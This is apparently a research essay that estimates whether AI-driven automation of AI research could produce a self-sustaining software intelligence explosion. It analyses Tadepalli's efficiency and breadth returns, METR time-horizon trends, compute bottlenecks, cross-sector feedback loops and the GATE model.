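The trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. Errors in the human times seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. That uncertainty matters less for Tadepalli's calculation, which uses the horizon's growth rate and not its level.

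### From task length to breadth

Tadepalli converts time horizons into breadth of automation by assuming that an AI model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. In reality, the chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. A stricter standard, such as 80 percent success, would give shorter horizons, but METR found the same doubling time for both standards.

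Tadepalli also weights each task by how long it takes a person, so one ten-hour task counts as much as ten one-hour tasks. Half of the tasks in his sample take less than about 25 minutes, but tasks longer than four hours account for 74 percent of the total working time.

The remaining assumption is that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours in tasks longer than some length falls as a power of that length. If h is the horizon, the share of work that only people can do is then

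1 − α = c h^(−k)

where c is a constant and k is the tail index. A higher k means that very long tasks take up less of the work. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−k), whatever the horizon was before. Tadepalli estimates that k is 1.31, which makes this factor 0.40, so each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work.

If people still have to do 50 percent of the work, one doubling of the horizon reduces their share to 20 percent, a second to 8 percent and a third to about 3 percent. Three doublings take 13 months at the rate Tadepalli uses and 11 months at the newer rate.

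Taking logarithms of the equation and differentiating with respect to time gives θ, the rate at which AI takes over the remaining tasks:

θ = k g_h = 1.31 × 1.93 ≈ 2.53 log points a year

Here g_h is the growth rate of the horizon. At this rate, the human-only share shrinks by 92 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimated a rate of 1.7 percent a year for American private business since 1950, so AI would be taking over AI research about 150 times as fast as machines took over work in the economy.

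The fitted distribution also implies an implausibly high level of automation. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. At a horizon of 16 hours, 88 percent of the work in Tadepalli's sample would no longer need people, and at 27 hours, 94 percent. Yet in August 2026 AI was doing 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision.

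Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model that fails half the time on tasks at its horizon still needs someone to check its work. But the gap is so large that METR's tasks probably leave out much of researchers' work. Tadepalli's method could still give the right growth rate if real research had the same kind of tail as the test tasks, but nobody has shown that it does.

### A tail fitted to 15 tasks

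Tadepalli fits k only to tasks with measured human times, excluding the very short ones. That leaves 96 tasks, 15 of them longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, and the best public models already have longer horizons than that, so any estimate of how much work the next doubling will automate is an extrapolation.

The result depends heavily on where the tail starts:

| Tasks in the fit | Number of tasks | Tail index (k) | Human-only share after three doublings, starting from 50% |
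|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks longer than 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 17% |
| METR tasks longer than 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 11% |
| METR tasks longer than 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 3% |
| Open-source programming issues longer than 4 hours | 21 | 1.87 | 1% |

Tadepalli takes 0.52 to 1.87 as the plausible range for k. The upper end is probably too high, because most of the tasks missing from the data are long ones. Of the 31 tasks that METR expects to take a person eight hours or more, only five have measured times, and Tadepalli drops the rest. The programming issues come from a study in which METR asked developers to submit work they expected to finish within two hours. Leaving out long tasks makes the tail look thinner than it is, which raises k.

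There is a way to check this. If the tail really is Pareto, counting every task equally should give an index exactly one higher than weighting tasks by their hours. Tadepalli's fit to the same 15 tasks gives 1.74 when it counts them equally, which implies a k of 0.74 instead of 1.31. The difference could be chance, since the sample is small, but it could also arise because the sample left out long tasks, each of which would contain many hours. With a k of 0.74, each doubling of the horizon automates 40 percent of the remaining work instead of 60 percent.

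Better data would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the current pace, the horizon could pass 32 hours before anyone finished the measurements.

### Estimating the breadth returns

Breadth supports a self-sustaining acceleration if the breadth returns, r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β), exceed one. On a balanced growth path, λ/β equals g_A/g_R, where g_R is the growth rate of research staff. Since μg_A is θ, the breadth returns equal θ/((1−σ)g_R). Tadepalli's value for g_R is 0.86 log points a year. Calculating the returns also requires values for θ and σ.

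One is the share of horizon growth that comes from software, because a software intelligence explosion has to work without additional compute. Tadepalli takes this from a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which assumes that the horizon grows in proportion to effective training compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improved by 1.27 log points a year and training compute grew 4.5-fold, or by 1.50 log points. The software share is therefore

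1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50) ≈ 0.46

Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress gives a range of 31 to 71 percent. Two other ways of dividing up AI progress give 40 and 52 percent.

The other number is σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which no one has estimated directly. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model of the effects of automation. Other models of AI and growth use 0.5 or 0.67. These values all draw on studies of how easily machines replace workers across whole economies, which may be quite different from how easily a laboratory can make up for poor experimental design with more programming. Estimates of substitution between research labour and experiment compute conflict, and they concern a different kind of compute.

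With these inputs, and the software share to three decimal places, the breadth returns are

r_C = (0.458 × 1.31 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Each doubling of cumulative research effort would then cut the human-only share by a factor of 2.5 and raise the ceiling on research effort about 11-fold. The ceiling only has to double to sustain the growth rate.

Replacing 1.93 with the newer trend of 2.31 log points a year raises the breadth returns to about 4.1. This figure is for comparison and is not a published estimate. It combines a trend from METR's new, harder tasks with a tail index from the old ones, and assumes that software still accounts for 46 percent of the growth.

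The next table changes one input at a time. Apart from the baseline, its figures are also calculations from Tadepalli's formula.

| Assumption | Breadth returns (r_C) |
|---|---|
| Tadepalli's baseline | 3.45 |
| Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | 4.1 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days | 2.3 |
| Tail index of 0.74 | 2.0 |
| Tail index of 0.52 | 1.4 |
| Software share of 31 percent | 2.3 |
| σ of 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti | 1.9 |
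| σ of 0 | 1.3 |

None of these changes brings the breadth returns below one by itself, but two together can. With a tail index of 0.52 and a σ of 0.3, the returns fall to about 0.8. Tadepalli's simulations, which vary all the inputs, give a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22 and a median of 2.01. The median is lower than the baseline mainly because the baseline values of k and σ are toward the high end of their ranges. About 2 is probably a better summary of the evidence than 3.45, especially since the missing long tasks suggest a lower k.

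The software share could be a bigger problem than its range suggests. The rate of algorithmic improvement, 1.27 log points a year, comes from years when compute was growing, so it may be too high for a developer with fixed compute. If algorithms improved by less than about 26 percent a year (0.23 log points) with fixed compute, the software share would fall below 13 percent and the breadth returns below one. At the retraining study's rate of 9 percent a year, the breadth returns would be about 0.4. That rate is probably too low, but Tadepalli gives it a sixth of the weight in his estimate of efficiency and none in his estimate of the software share, although both are supposed to describe progress with fixed compute.

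Anthropic's catalogue provides another rough check. If we treat its figures as a measure of α, the human-only share fell from 99 to 74 percent in five months, or by about 0.70 log points a year. Using this rate instead of 2.53 and keeping Tadepalli's other inputs gives breadth returns of about 0.95. Five months at one company is too short a period to show a reliable trend, and the early part of a rapid rise can look slow by this measure. For example, the annual rate would more than double if the share of work done with only high-level supervision rose from 26 to 60 percent in the following five months. Still, the only direct data on breadth imply much slower growth than the time horizons do.

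### Tidy tests and messy research

METR's test tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require little knowledge of anything outside the task. Real research often has none of these features. METR rates its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that are common in real work. The average score is 3.2 out of 16, and no task scores above 8.

Recent progress may have been fastest on this kind of well-defined work. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

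METR has started to test messier work. In one new task, AI models had to design AI evaluations that METR's researchers would find useful. The researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

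The estimate of breadth returns depends less on the size of the gap between tidy and messy work than on whether the gap is growing. If horizons on real research were always a thirtieth as long as those on tests, they would double just as often, and the estimate would not change. The OpenAI figures that Naam analysed are more worrying because the gap widened between June and October. If horizons on real work took twice as long to double as Tadepalli assumes, the breadth returns would fall from 3.45 to 1.7. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so AI may still take over messy work, but later.

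Length may also be the wrong way to rank the remaining tasks. In Tadepalli's model, the last human tasks are the longest ones, and AI eventually automates them as its horizon grows. But choosing between two research directions can take an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. Suppose that such judgements make up 10 percent of research work and that longer horizons do nothing to automate them. Starting from a human-only share of 50 percent, three doublings of the horizon would then leave about 13 percent of the work to people instead of 3 percent. The share could never fall below 10 percent, so the breadth returns would eventually drop to zero, but only after AI had become able to do 90 percent of the work.

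## Whether compute holds progress back or grows with it

Tadepalli's model assumes a fixed stock of compute and counts only the part that runs AI researchers. But AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so progress could slow for lack of experiments even if AI could do every research task cheaply. The stock of compute also may not stay fixed for long, because better AI brings in money and helps people design better chips.

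Experiments already use most of the research compute at some developers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10 percent into final training runs. The estimate counts as experiments all training that didn't directly shape a released model.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add experiment compute to the usual model. They assume that AI can do everything a human researcher can, so breadth plays no role. Algorithms improve according to

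dA/dt = δ A^(1−β) F^λ

F = [γ K^ρ + (1−γ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here A is the quality of algorithms, F is research effort, K is experiment compute and γ is the weight on that compute. L is research labour, which is human staff plus a number of AI researchers that grows in proportion to A. The elasticity σ now describes how easily labour can replace experiment compute, not how easily one task can replace another. For example, researchers with more time might design their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them.

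If σ is above one, labour can make up for scarce compute without limit, and progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, as in the models without experiments. If σ is exactly one, a one percent increase in labour always raises research effort by 1−γ percent, so the condition becomes (1−γ)λ > β. Davidson and Houlden use this version, with γ at 0.5.

If σ is below one, ρ is negative, and L^ρ goes to zero as AI researchers multiply. Research effort then approaches

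F = γ^(−σ/(1−σ)) K

K is fixed, so research effort stops growing, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(−β). This rate can rise only if β is negative (equivalently, if φ = 1−β exceeds one). Each discovery would then make the next percentage gain easier, and a human team of constant size could have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and the available estimates of β are all positive.

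The ceiling depends on how much of the research budget goes to compute. If compute starts at two thirds of spending, as it did at OpenAI after 2022, unlimited labour can raise research effort by only 50 percent when σ is 0.5, but fivefold when σ is 0.8.

### Two estimates from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to changing prices. A company that keeps its costs down buys labour and compute until an extra dollar helps equally in either. In the model, this means that

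ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If compute becomes one percent cheaper relative to labour, the company uses σ percent more of it per researcher.

The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even faster than that relative price fell. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

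But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need bigger experiments as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore counts the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier:

E = x K/T

T is the compute used in a frontier training run, and T/x is the least compute an experiment needs to give useful results. The price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not easily replace experiments with labour. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

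| Data or method | σ if all research compute counts | σ if experiments grow with frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wage levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the 0.89 in the first column is on the other side of the threshold of one, though too close to it to be distinguished from one with these data. Even a σ of exactly 0.89 would rule out an endless explosion but allow a great deal of progress first, since research effort could rise about 30-fold with compute at two thirds of spending.

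The weakest part of the data is research compute, which companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assume it was one third of training compute for every company and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The 90 percent estimate for the same company and year implies a ratio of research to training compute 27 times as high. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't affect σ, because the method depends only on changes, but nobody knows whether the ratio stayed constant.

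This assumption is a bigger problem for the second version, because it keeps the number of frontier experiments the same every year. The number of staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled each year from 2022 to 2024. If σ were zero, those new employees would have contributed nothing, and algorithmic progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. But Cunningham and colleagues describe its historical pace as smooth and steady. So either the number of useful experiments grew, or researchers can partly make up for a shortage of them.

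The first version has a problem too. Adding the size of training runs to the regression changes σ completely, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

They suggest an easy way to learn more, which is to ask managers at AI companies to estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or double both. If doubling either one alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, the two would be complements.

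### Getting more from the same experiments

Even if experiments and labour are complements, better AI might get more out of a fixed amount of experiment compute, for example by learning more from small experiments. Here x is how many times larger a frontier run is than the run researchers need to predict its results, so if they can use a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. A constant x, however large, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, but AI might raise x by getting better at these predictions.

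Suppose x rises by v percent for each one percent rise in A, with v below one. When σ is below one, the number of useful experiments eventually limits research effort, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λv−β). Progress then accelerates if λv exceeds β. With Davidson and Houlden's median values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, v would have to exceed 0.42, so each doubling of A would have to make a useful experiment about a quarter smaller. Nobody has measured v. If experiments are complements to labour, a large enough v is a third requirement for self-sustaining acceleration, alongside Tadepalli's conditions on efficiency and breadth.

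Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given ability, so the same compute could run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu reply that the frontier run benefits just as much, so the ratio of research compute to training compute stays the same. If an experiment only has to reach a certain ability, the number of experiments rises in proportion to A, and the original condition, λ > β, applies again. If it has to use nearly as much raw compute as the frontier run, better algorithms don't allow more experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's objection holds. The second case seems more likely for methods whose benefits appear only at large scale, such as the transformer.

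A developer could also move compute from training to research. Raising research's share from a quarter to three quarters would allow nine times as many frontier-sized experiments. But this gain comes only once, and the developer would have to train smaller models.

### When sectors improve each other

Davidson and colleagues drop the assumption of fixed compute. Their model links software, hardware and the rest of the economy in what they call an innovation network, where progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. The difficulty of finding new ideas is set separately for each sector. Better software provides more AI researchers, which can help design chips, and better chips can run still more AI researchers.

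A simplified version with two sectors shows how this works. Let S be software efficiency and H the computing power of a fixed budget's worth of chips, so that AI research labour is proportional to S × H. If one percent more AI labour speeds up software research by a percent and hardware research by b percent, the growth rates are

g_S = c_S (SH)^a S^(−β_S)

g_H = c_H (SH)^b H^(−β_H)

where c_S and c_H are constants. For both growth rates to stay constant, the gains from extra AI labour must exactly offset idea difficulty in each sector:

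β_S g_S = a (g_S + g_H)

β_H g_H = b (g_S + g_H)

Dividing each line by its β and adding the two gives

g_S + g_H = (a/β_S + b/β_H)(g_S + g_H)

Steady growth is possible only if the first bracket equals one. Growth accelerates if the bracket is larger than one and fades if it is smaller. Because the two sectors' returns add up, two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can sustain one together.

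Suppose AI does all the software research, a is 0.4 and β_S is 0.5. Software then contributes 0.8 to the sum. Suppose also that AI does a tenth of the hardware research, so b is 0.1, and that β_H is 0.2, in line with the record of chip density. Hardware then contributes 0.5, for a total of 1.3.

With more than two sectors, the calculation needs a table of every effect that one sector has on another. For this example the table is:

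| A one percent improvement in | Change in software's yearly gain | Change in hardware's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Hardware | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which a suitable mix of improvements reproduces itself, exceeds one. Here the mix is one percent better software and half a percent better hardware. Together they raise software's yearly gain by 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 percent and hardware's by 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 percent. Each figure is 1.1 times the initial improvement in that sector, so the eigenvalue is 1.1. If each sector benefited only from its own progress, the factor would be 0.9 in both, and growth would fade.

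Growth accelerates slowly in this example, since each doubling of software efficiency eventually raises the growth rate by only about 4 percent. But automating anything above 4 percent of hardware research is enough to start the acceleration, because chips have improved so much per unit of research. This helps explain why Davidson and colleagues' simulation needed only 5 percent automation outside software to produce a singularity.

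The example assumes that AI's contribution to hardware research never shrinks, however plentiful AI labour becomes. If research tasks are complements, b will eventually fall towards zero unless AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Suppose the substitution elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and AI labour triples every year. If AI takes over 10 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling on research effort rises by only 23 percent a year, so human tasks soon become the bottleneck. If AI takes over half of them each year, the ceiling quadruples every year and stays ahead of AI labour.

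### Loops that run through money

Better AI can also increase compute by paying for it. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration in which the strengths of three kinds of loop must add up to more than one:

- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- More capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data and so makes AI more capable again. This loop can run without any better algorithms.
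- More capable AI raises output, which pays for more experiment and inference compute, and that compute helps researchers find better algorithms.

The condition assumes that spending on compute rises in proportion to output, which here can mean the output of the whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company. It also needs five elasticities that the simpler condition doesn't, and Cunningham and colleagues have not yet calibrated the condition.

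We can make a rough estimate from their other figures, which imply a strength of 0.56 for the loop through algorithms and a gain of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each log unit of training compute. If compute makes up two thirds of research inputs and we leave data aside, the strengths of the three loops add up to more than one when each index point raises output by more than about 4 percent. If the loop through algorithms has a strength of only 0.19, the lower figure that allows for staff being a third of research inputs, the threshold is about 7.5 percent.

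At 4 percent a point, the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 would have nearly doubled world output. Actual growth has been far less. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has roughly tripled each year, or grown at least 7 percent a point over those 16 points. But some of that growth came from more customers using AI rather than from better models, and investors still pay for most of the companies' spending. Chip prices also rise substantially when the whole industry buys more chips, though not when a single company does.

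### GATE and the cost of building faster

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy that includes rising chip costs. It divides investment between chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. Hardware and software each improve according to Jones's equation, with research effort measured in dollars, and progress in both slows as they approach a physical or mathematical limit.

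Software improvements take effect sooner than hardware improvements because they apply to every existing chip, not only to new ones. In GATE, chips lose about 30 percent of their value each year through wear and obsolescence. Suppose a developer spends just enough to replace its old chips, and then new chips become twice as powerful for the same price. Its total computing power rises by only 26 percent in the first year and takes 2.3 years to get halfway to its new level. If software became twice as efficient instead, the developer would get the whole gain at once.

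Buying chips faster also makes them disproportionately expensive, because production depends on specialised equipment and factories that take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. GATE assumes costs rise more than quadratically with the pace of expansion.

The resulting compute goes to training or inference. The share of the economy's tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Inference compute runs "digital workers" on the automated tasks and can partly replace training. For example, a 100-fold increase in inference compute might have the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute. The digital workers raise output, some of which pays for the next round of investment. An imaginary planner chooses all the spending to maximise the value of present and future consumption.

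Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, find in simulations that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and that it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 percent. They also tried a more pessimistic version, in which investors are uncertain, developers capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated.

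These growth rates can't last unless automation keeps advancing. GATE's substitution elasticity of 0.61 means that AI doing 30 percent of tasks can raise the economy's total labour input at most about 2.5-fold, even with unlimited digital workers.

In the simulations, the optimal investment in AI is also $25 trillion in 2025 alone, about a quarter of world output. The largest actual commitment Potlogea and Ho mention is $500 billion, for OpenAI's Stargate project. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but say they can't fully explain it. If investors are uncertain and developers capture only part of the value, the figure falls to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual spending.

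This is also a serious problem for the growth forecasts, because the digital workers run on the chips that this investment buys. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI also notes that the model lets AI replace people in physical work without robots, which makes growth too fast, and leaves out progress in other technologies, which makes it too slow.

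GATE can't show whether AI research could accelerate on its own, because research in the model depends on spending rather than on the number of AI researchers. Software in the model could therefore improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 percent.

### How long each loop takes

All the loops can add to an acceleration, but they run at very different speeds.

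| Loop | What one round involves | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve a tool or a model and use it on existing chips | Seconds for some tools, three months or more for a large training run |
| Chip production | Raise money and build a new factory | 1.6 to 2.2 years for the factory |
| Chip design | Replace old chips with better ones | 2.3 years for half the gain, once the new chips are on sale |
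| Whole economy | Automate work across industries and invest the extra output | About a decade in GATE's simulations |

If the software loop can sustain itself, the other loops hardly matter at first. The world's stock of AI computing power currently grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. In Chan and colleagues' example, software eventually doubles every two weeks, so compute would be almost constant by comparison. But if the software loop falls a little short of sustaining itself, the slower loops could decide the outcome. Progress might still accelerate, but over years rather than months, because each round of improvement would have to wait for new chips.

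A shortage of experiments wouldn't stop progress either, as long as compute kept growing. If AI labour were unlimited and research effort tracked experiment compute, software would improve about 3.3-fold a year with returns to research of one, which is close to its recent pace. Compute growth would determine the speed, and more AI labour would add nothing. Progress would be slower if experiments also had to grow with frontier models.

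Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends in compute and investment can continue until 2030. It names a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Local opposition has already led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A slowdown in construction would weaken every loop that depends on new chips, but it would hold back the software loop only if researchers can't manage with fewer experiments.

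## Which effect dominates under which assumptions

If compute is held fixed, long-run progress in Tadepalli's model depends on whether efficiency and breadth each outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas. Each does so if its return (r_E for efficiency, r_C for breadth) exceeds one. The central estimates are 1.07 for r_E and 3.45 for r_C, so progress would eventually accelerate, but r_E is so close to one that a small measurement error could reverse this result.

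Tadepalli therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each of the 200,000 runs drew random values for six inputs and calculated both ratios.

| Ratio | Draws in which it exceeds one | Middle 95% of draws | Median draw | With central inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_E (efficiency) | 56% | 0.45 to 2.52 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| r_C (breadth) | 85% | 0.60 to 8.22 | 2.01 | 3.45 |
| Whichever is smaller | 49% | 0.44 to 2.21 | 0.99 | 1.07 |

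Both conditions hold in 49 percent of draws. Only the breadth condition holds in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws, which Tadepalli considers a more robust result than the 49 percent. The 80 percent figure depends only on which ratio is lower. Both ratios are divided by the growth of research input, so an error in that growth rate cannot change the figure.

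### Why 49 percent is not a probability

The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. Other reasonable choices give very different shares, so the figure is not the chance of a software intelligence explosion.

The choice of efficiency estimates matters most. In a rough recalculation with every other range unchanged, the share is about 65 percent using only the estimate from inference prices and about 25 percent using only the three estimates from training. The breadth ranges also matter. If time horizons grew half as fast on real work as on tests, which Naam's figures suggest is possible, the median breadth returns would be about one and both conditions would hold in only about 30 percent of draws.

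The simulation also draws the six inputs independently, on the grounds that they come from unrelated data sources, but the quantities themselves are related. If algorithms improve more slowly than we think when compute is fixed, efficiency grows more slowly and software also contributes less to longer time horizons. The two conditions would therefore tend to hold or fail together. This is a smaller problem than the ranges, since the share of draws in which both conditions hold cannot exceed the 56 percent in which the efficiency condition holds.

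No choice of ranges for the six inputs can account for factors outside the model, such as a shortage of experiment compute, full automation, or AI with better research judgement than any person.

A draw also counts as an explosion if growth eventually accelerates, even if this takes decades, but not if progress becomes ten times faster and then slows. Forecasts of particular events are easier to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey in which experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated the chance that training compute and algorithmic efficiency, taken together, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. These figures are probabilities, though they are more than a year old.

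### Which measurement would settle the most

The simulation is more useful for showing which uncertainties matter. Tadepalli scores each draw one if both conditions hold and zero otherwise, then asks how much knowing one input exactly would reduce the variance of that score, on average.

| Input | Central value | Range | Variance removed by knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth (log points a year) | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
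| Growth of research input (log points a year) | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Tail index of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution elasticity (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Time-horizon growth (log points a year) | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | About 0% |

Knowing efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the variance, compared with 24 percent for knowing all five other inputs. The remaining 31 percent comes from how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs. For example, efficiency growth of 1.0 is enough if research input grows at 0.86 but not if it grows at 1.15.

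Sorting the draws by efficiency growth shows why efficiency matters so much. In the slowest fifth, efficiency grows at a rate below about 0.66, and research input almost always grows faster than that. Both conditions hold in 0 percent of these draws. In the fastest fifth, efficiency grows at a rate above about 1.29, which exceeds the highest growth rate for research input. The efficiency condition therefore always holds, and both conditions hold in 85 percent of draws. The other 15 percent fail the breadth condition.

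The figure for time horizons is near zero because, within the ranges Tadepalli chose, the breadth condition usually holds regardless of exactly how fast the horizon grows. Breadth could still matter. If we knew that efficiency was growing quickly, all the remaining uncertainty would be about breadth. The range for time horizons also covers only the statistical error in METR's tests, not the possibility that real research differs from them.

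### Cases

In the next table, one or two inputs change and the others stay at their central values. The figures are calculated from Tadepalli's formulas. The last column also uses his result that, in the long run, each one percent increase in cumulative research changes the growth rate by r* − 1 percent, where r* is the smaller of the two returns. Doubling cumulative research, after allowing for duplicated work, therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r* − 1).

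| Assumption | r_E | r_C | Weaker effect | Change in growth rate per doubling of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 1.07 | 3.45 | Efficiency | +5% |
| Research input grows at 1.15 | 0.80 | 2.58 | Efficiency | −13% |
| Efficiency grows at 1.17 | 1.36 | 3.45 | Efficiency | +28% |
| Both of these changes | 1.02 | 2.58 | Efficiency | +1% |
| σ of 0 | 1.07 | 1.35 | Efficiency | +5% |
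| σ of 0, efficiency grows at 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.35 | Nearly equal | +27% |
| σ of 0.3, tail index of 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.76 | Breadth | −15% |
| σ of 0, tail index of 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.53 | Breadth | −28% |

Idea difficulty dominates wherever the last column is negative, because even the research that AI adds can't offset it. Counting experiment compute as a research input is enough to make the column negative. It raises the growth of research input to 1.15, so the same efficiency gains appear to have taken more research. Using the inference-price estimate of 1.17 for efficiency has the opposite effect. Together, the two changes almost cancel, leaving growth very close to exponential.

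If the other inputs are right, setting σ to zero does not change the long-run result, because breadth still improves faster than efficiency. Breadth becomes the weaker effect only if very long tasks also make up much more of the work than Tadepalli's central estimate implies. At a tail index of 0.52, AI's growing time horizon automates the remaining work too slowly for breadth to keep up with efficiency.

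In the central case, growth accelerates much more slowly than the word "explosion" suggests. The growth rate rises by only 5 percent each time cumulative research doubles, so research would have to double about 14 times for the growth rate to double. Rapid acceleration requires both returns to be well above one.

### Why progress can fall short today and still accelerate later

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop has a strength of about 0.56, well below the 1 it needs to sustain itself. This is compatible with central estimates that put both r_E and r_C above one, because those returns describe a distant future in which AI supplies nearly all research labour, or in which human-only tasks alone determine the pace of progress. Today the loop is weaker because people still do much of the research, and better AI doesn't increase the number of people.

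The effect is easiest to calculate when AI can do so many tasks that the developer can spread people and AI evenly over the work. Research effort is then simply total labour, L + X, where L is the number of human researchers and X is the labour AI supplies. The growth rate of technology is

g_A = δ (L + X)^λ A^(−β)

A one percent rise in A raises AI labour by η percent. Since AI makes up X/(L + X) of the total, research effort rises by η X/(L + X) percent, and the growth rate changes by

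λη X/(L + X) − β

percent. This is positive if

r_E × X/(L + X) > 1

which we can rearrange to

X/L > 1/(r_E − 1)

If r_E is 1.07, the right side is 1/0.07, so AI labour would have to be more than about 14 times human labour before progress accelerated without more chips or people. AI would also have to be able to do at least 93 percent of research tasks, because otherwise the developer couldn't spread that much AI labour evenly across tasks.

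The threshold depends heavily on r_E. It would be 2.8-fold at an r_E of 1.36, and about 57-fold at 1.02. At 1 or below, no amount of AI labour would be enough.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). If an agent-workday contributed as much as a researcher's workday, AI would supply 76 percent of the labour, and the strength of the loop would be 0.76 × 1.07, or 0.81. But the figure measures how long agents ran, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, so three agents that spend a day on a problem and fail count as three workdays.

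The ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays is probably rising fast. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If running time had doubled just as often, it would have risen from 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August to more than 14 by late October. Most of that growth must come from giving agents more compute, since efficiency doubles only about every nine months. With compute fixed, efficiency gains at their recent pace would take about 20 months to produce the same rise.

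### When breadth matters more in the short run

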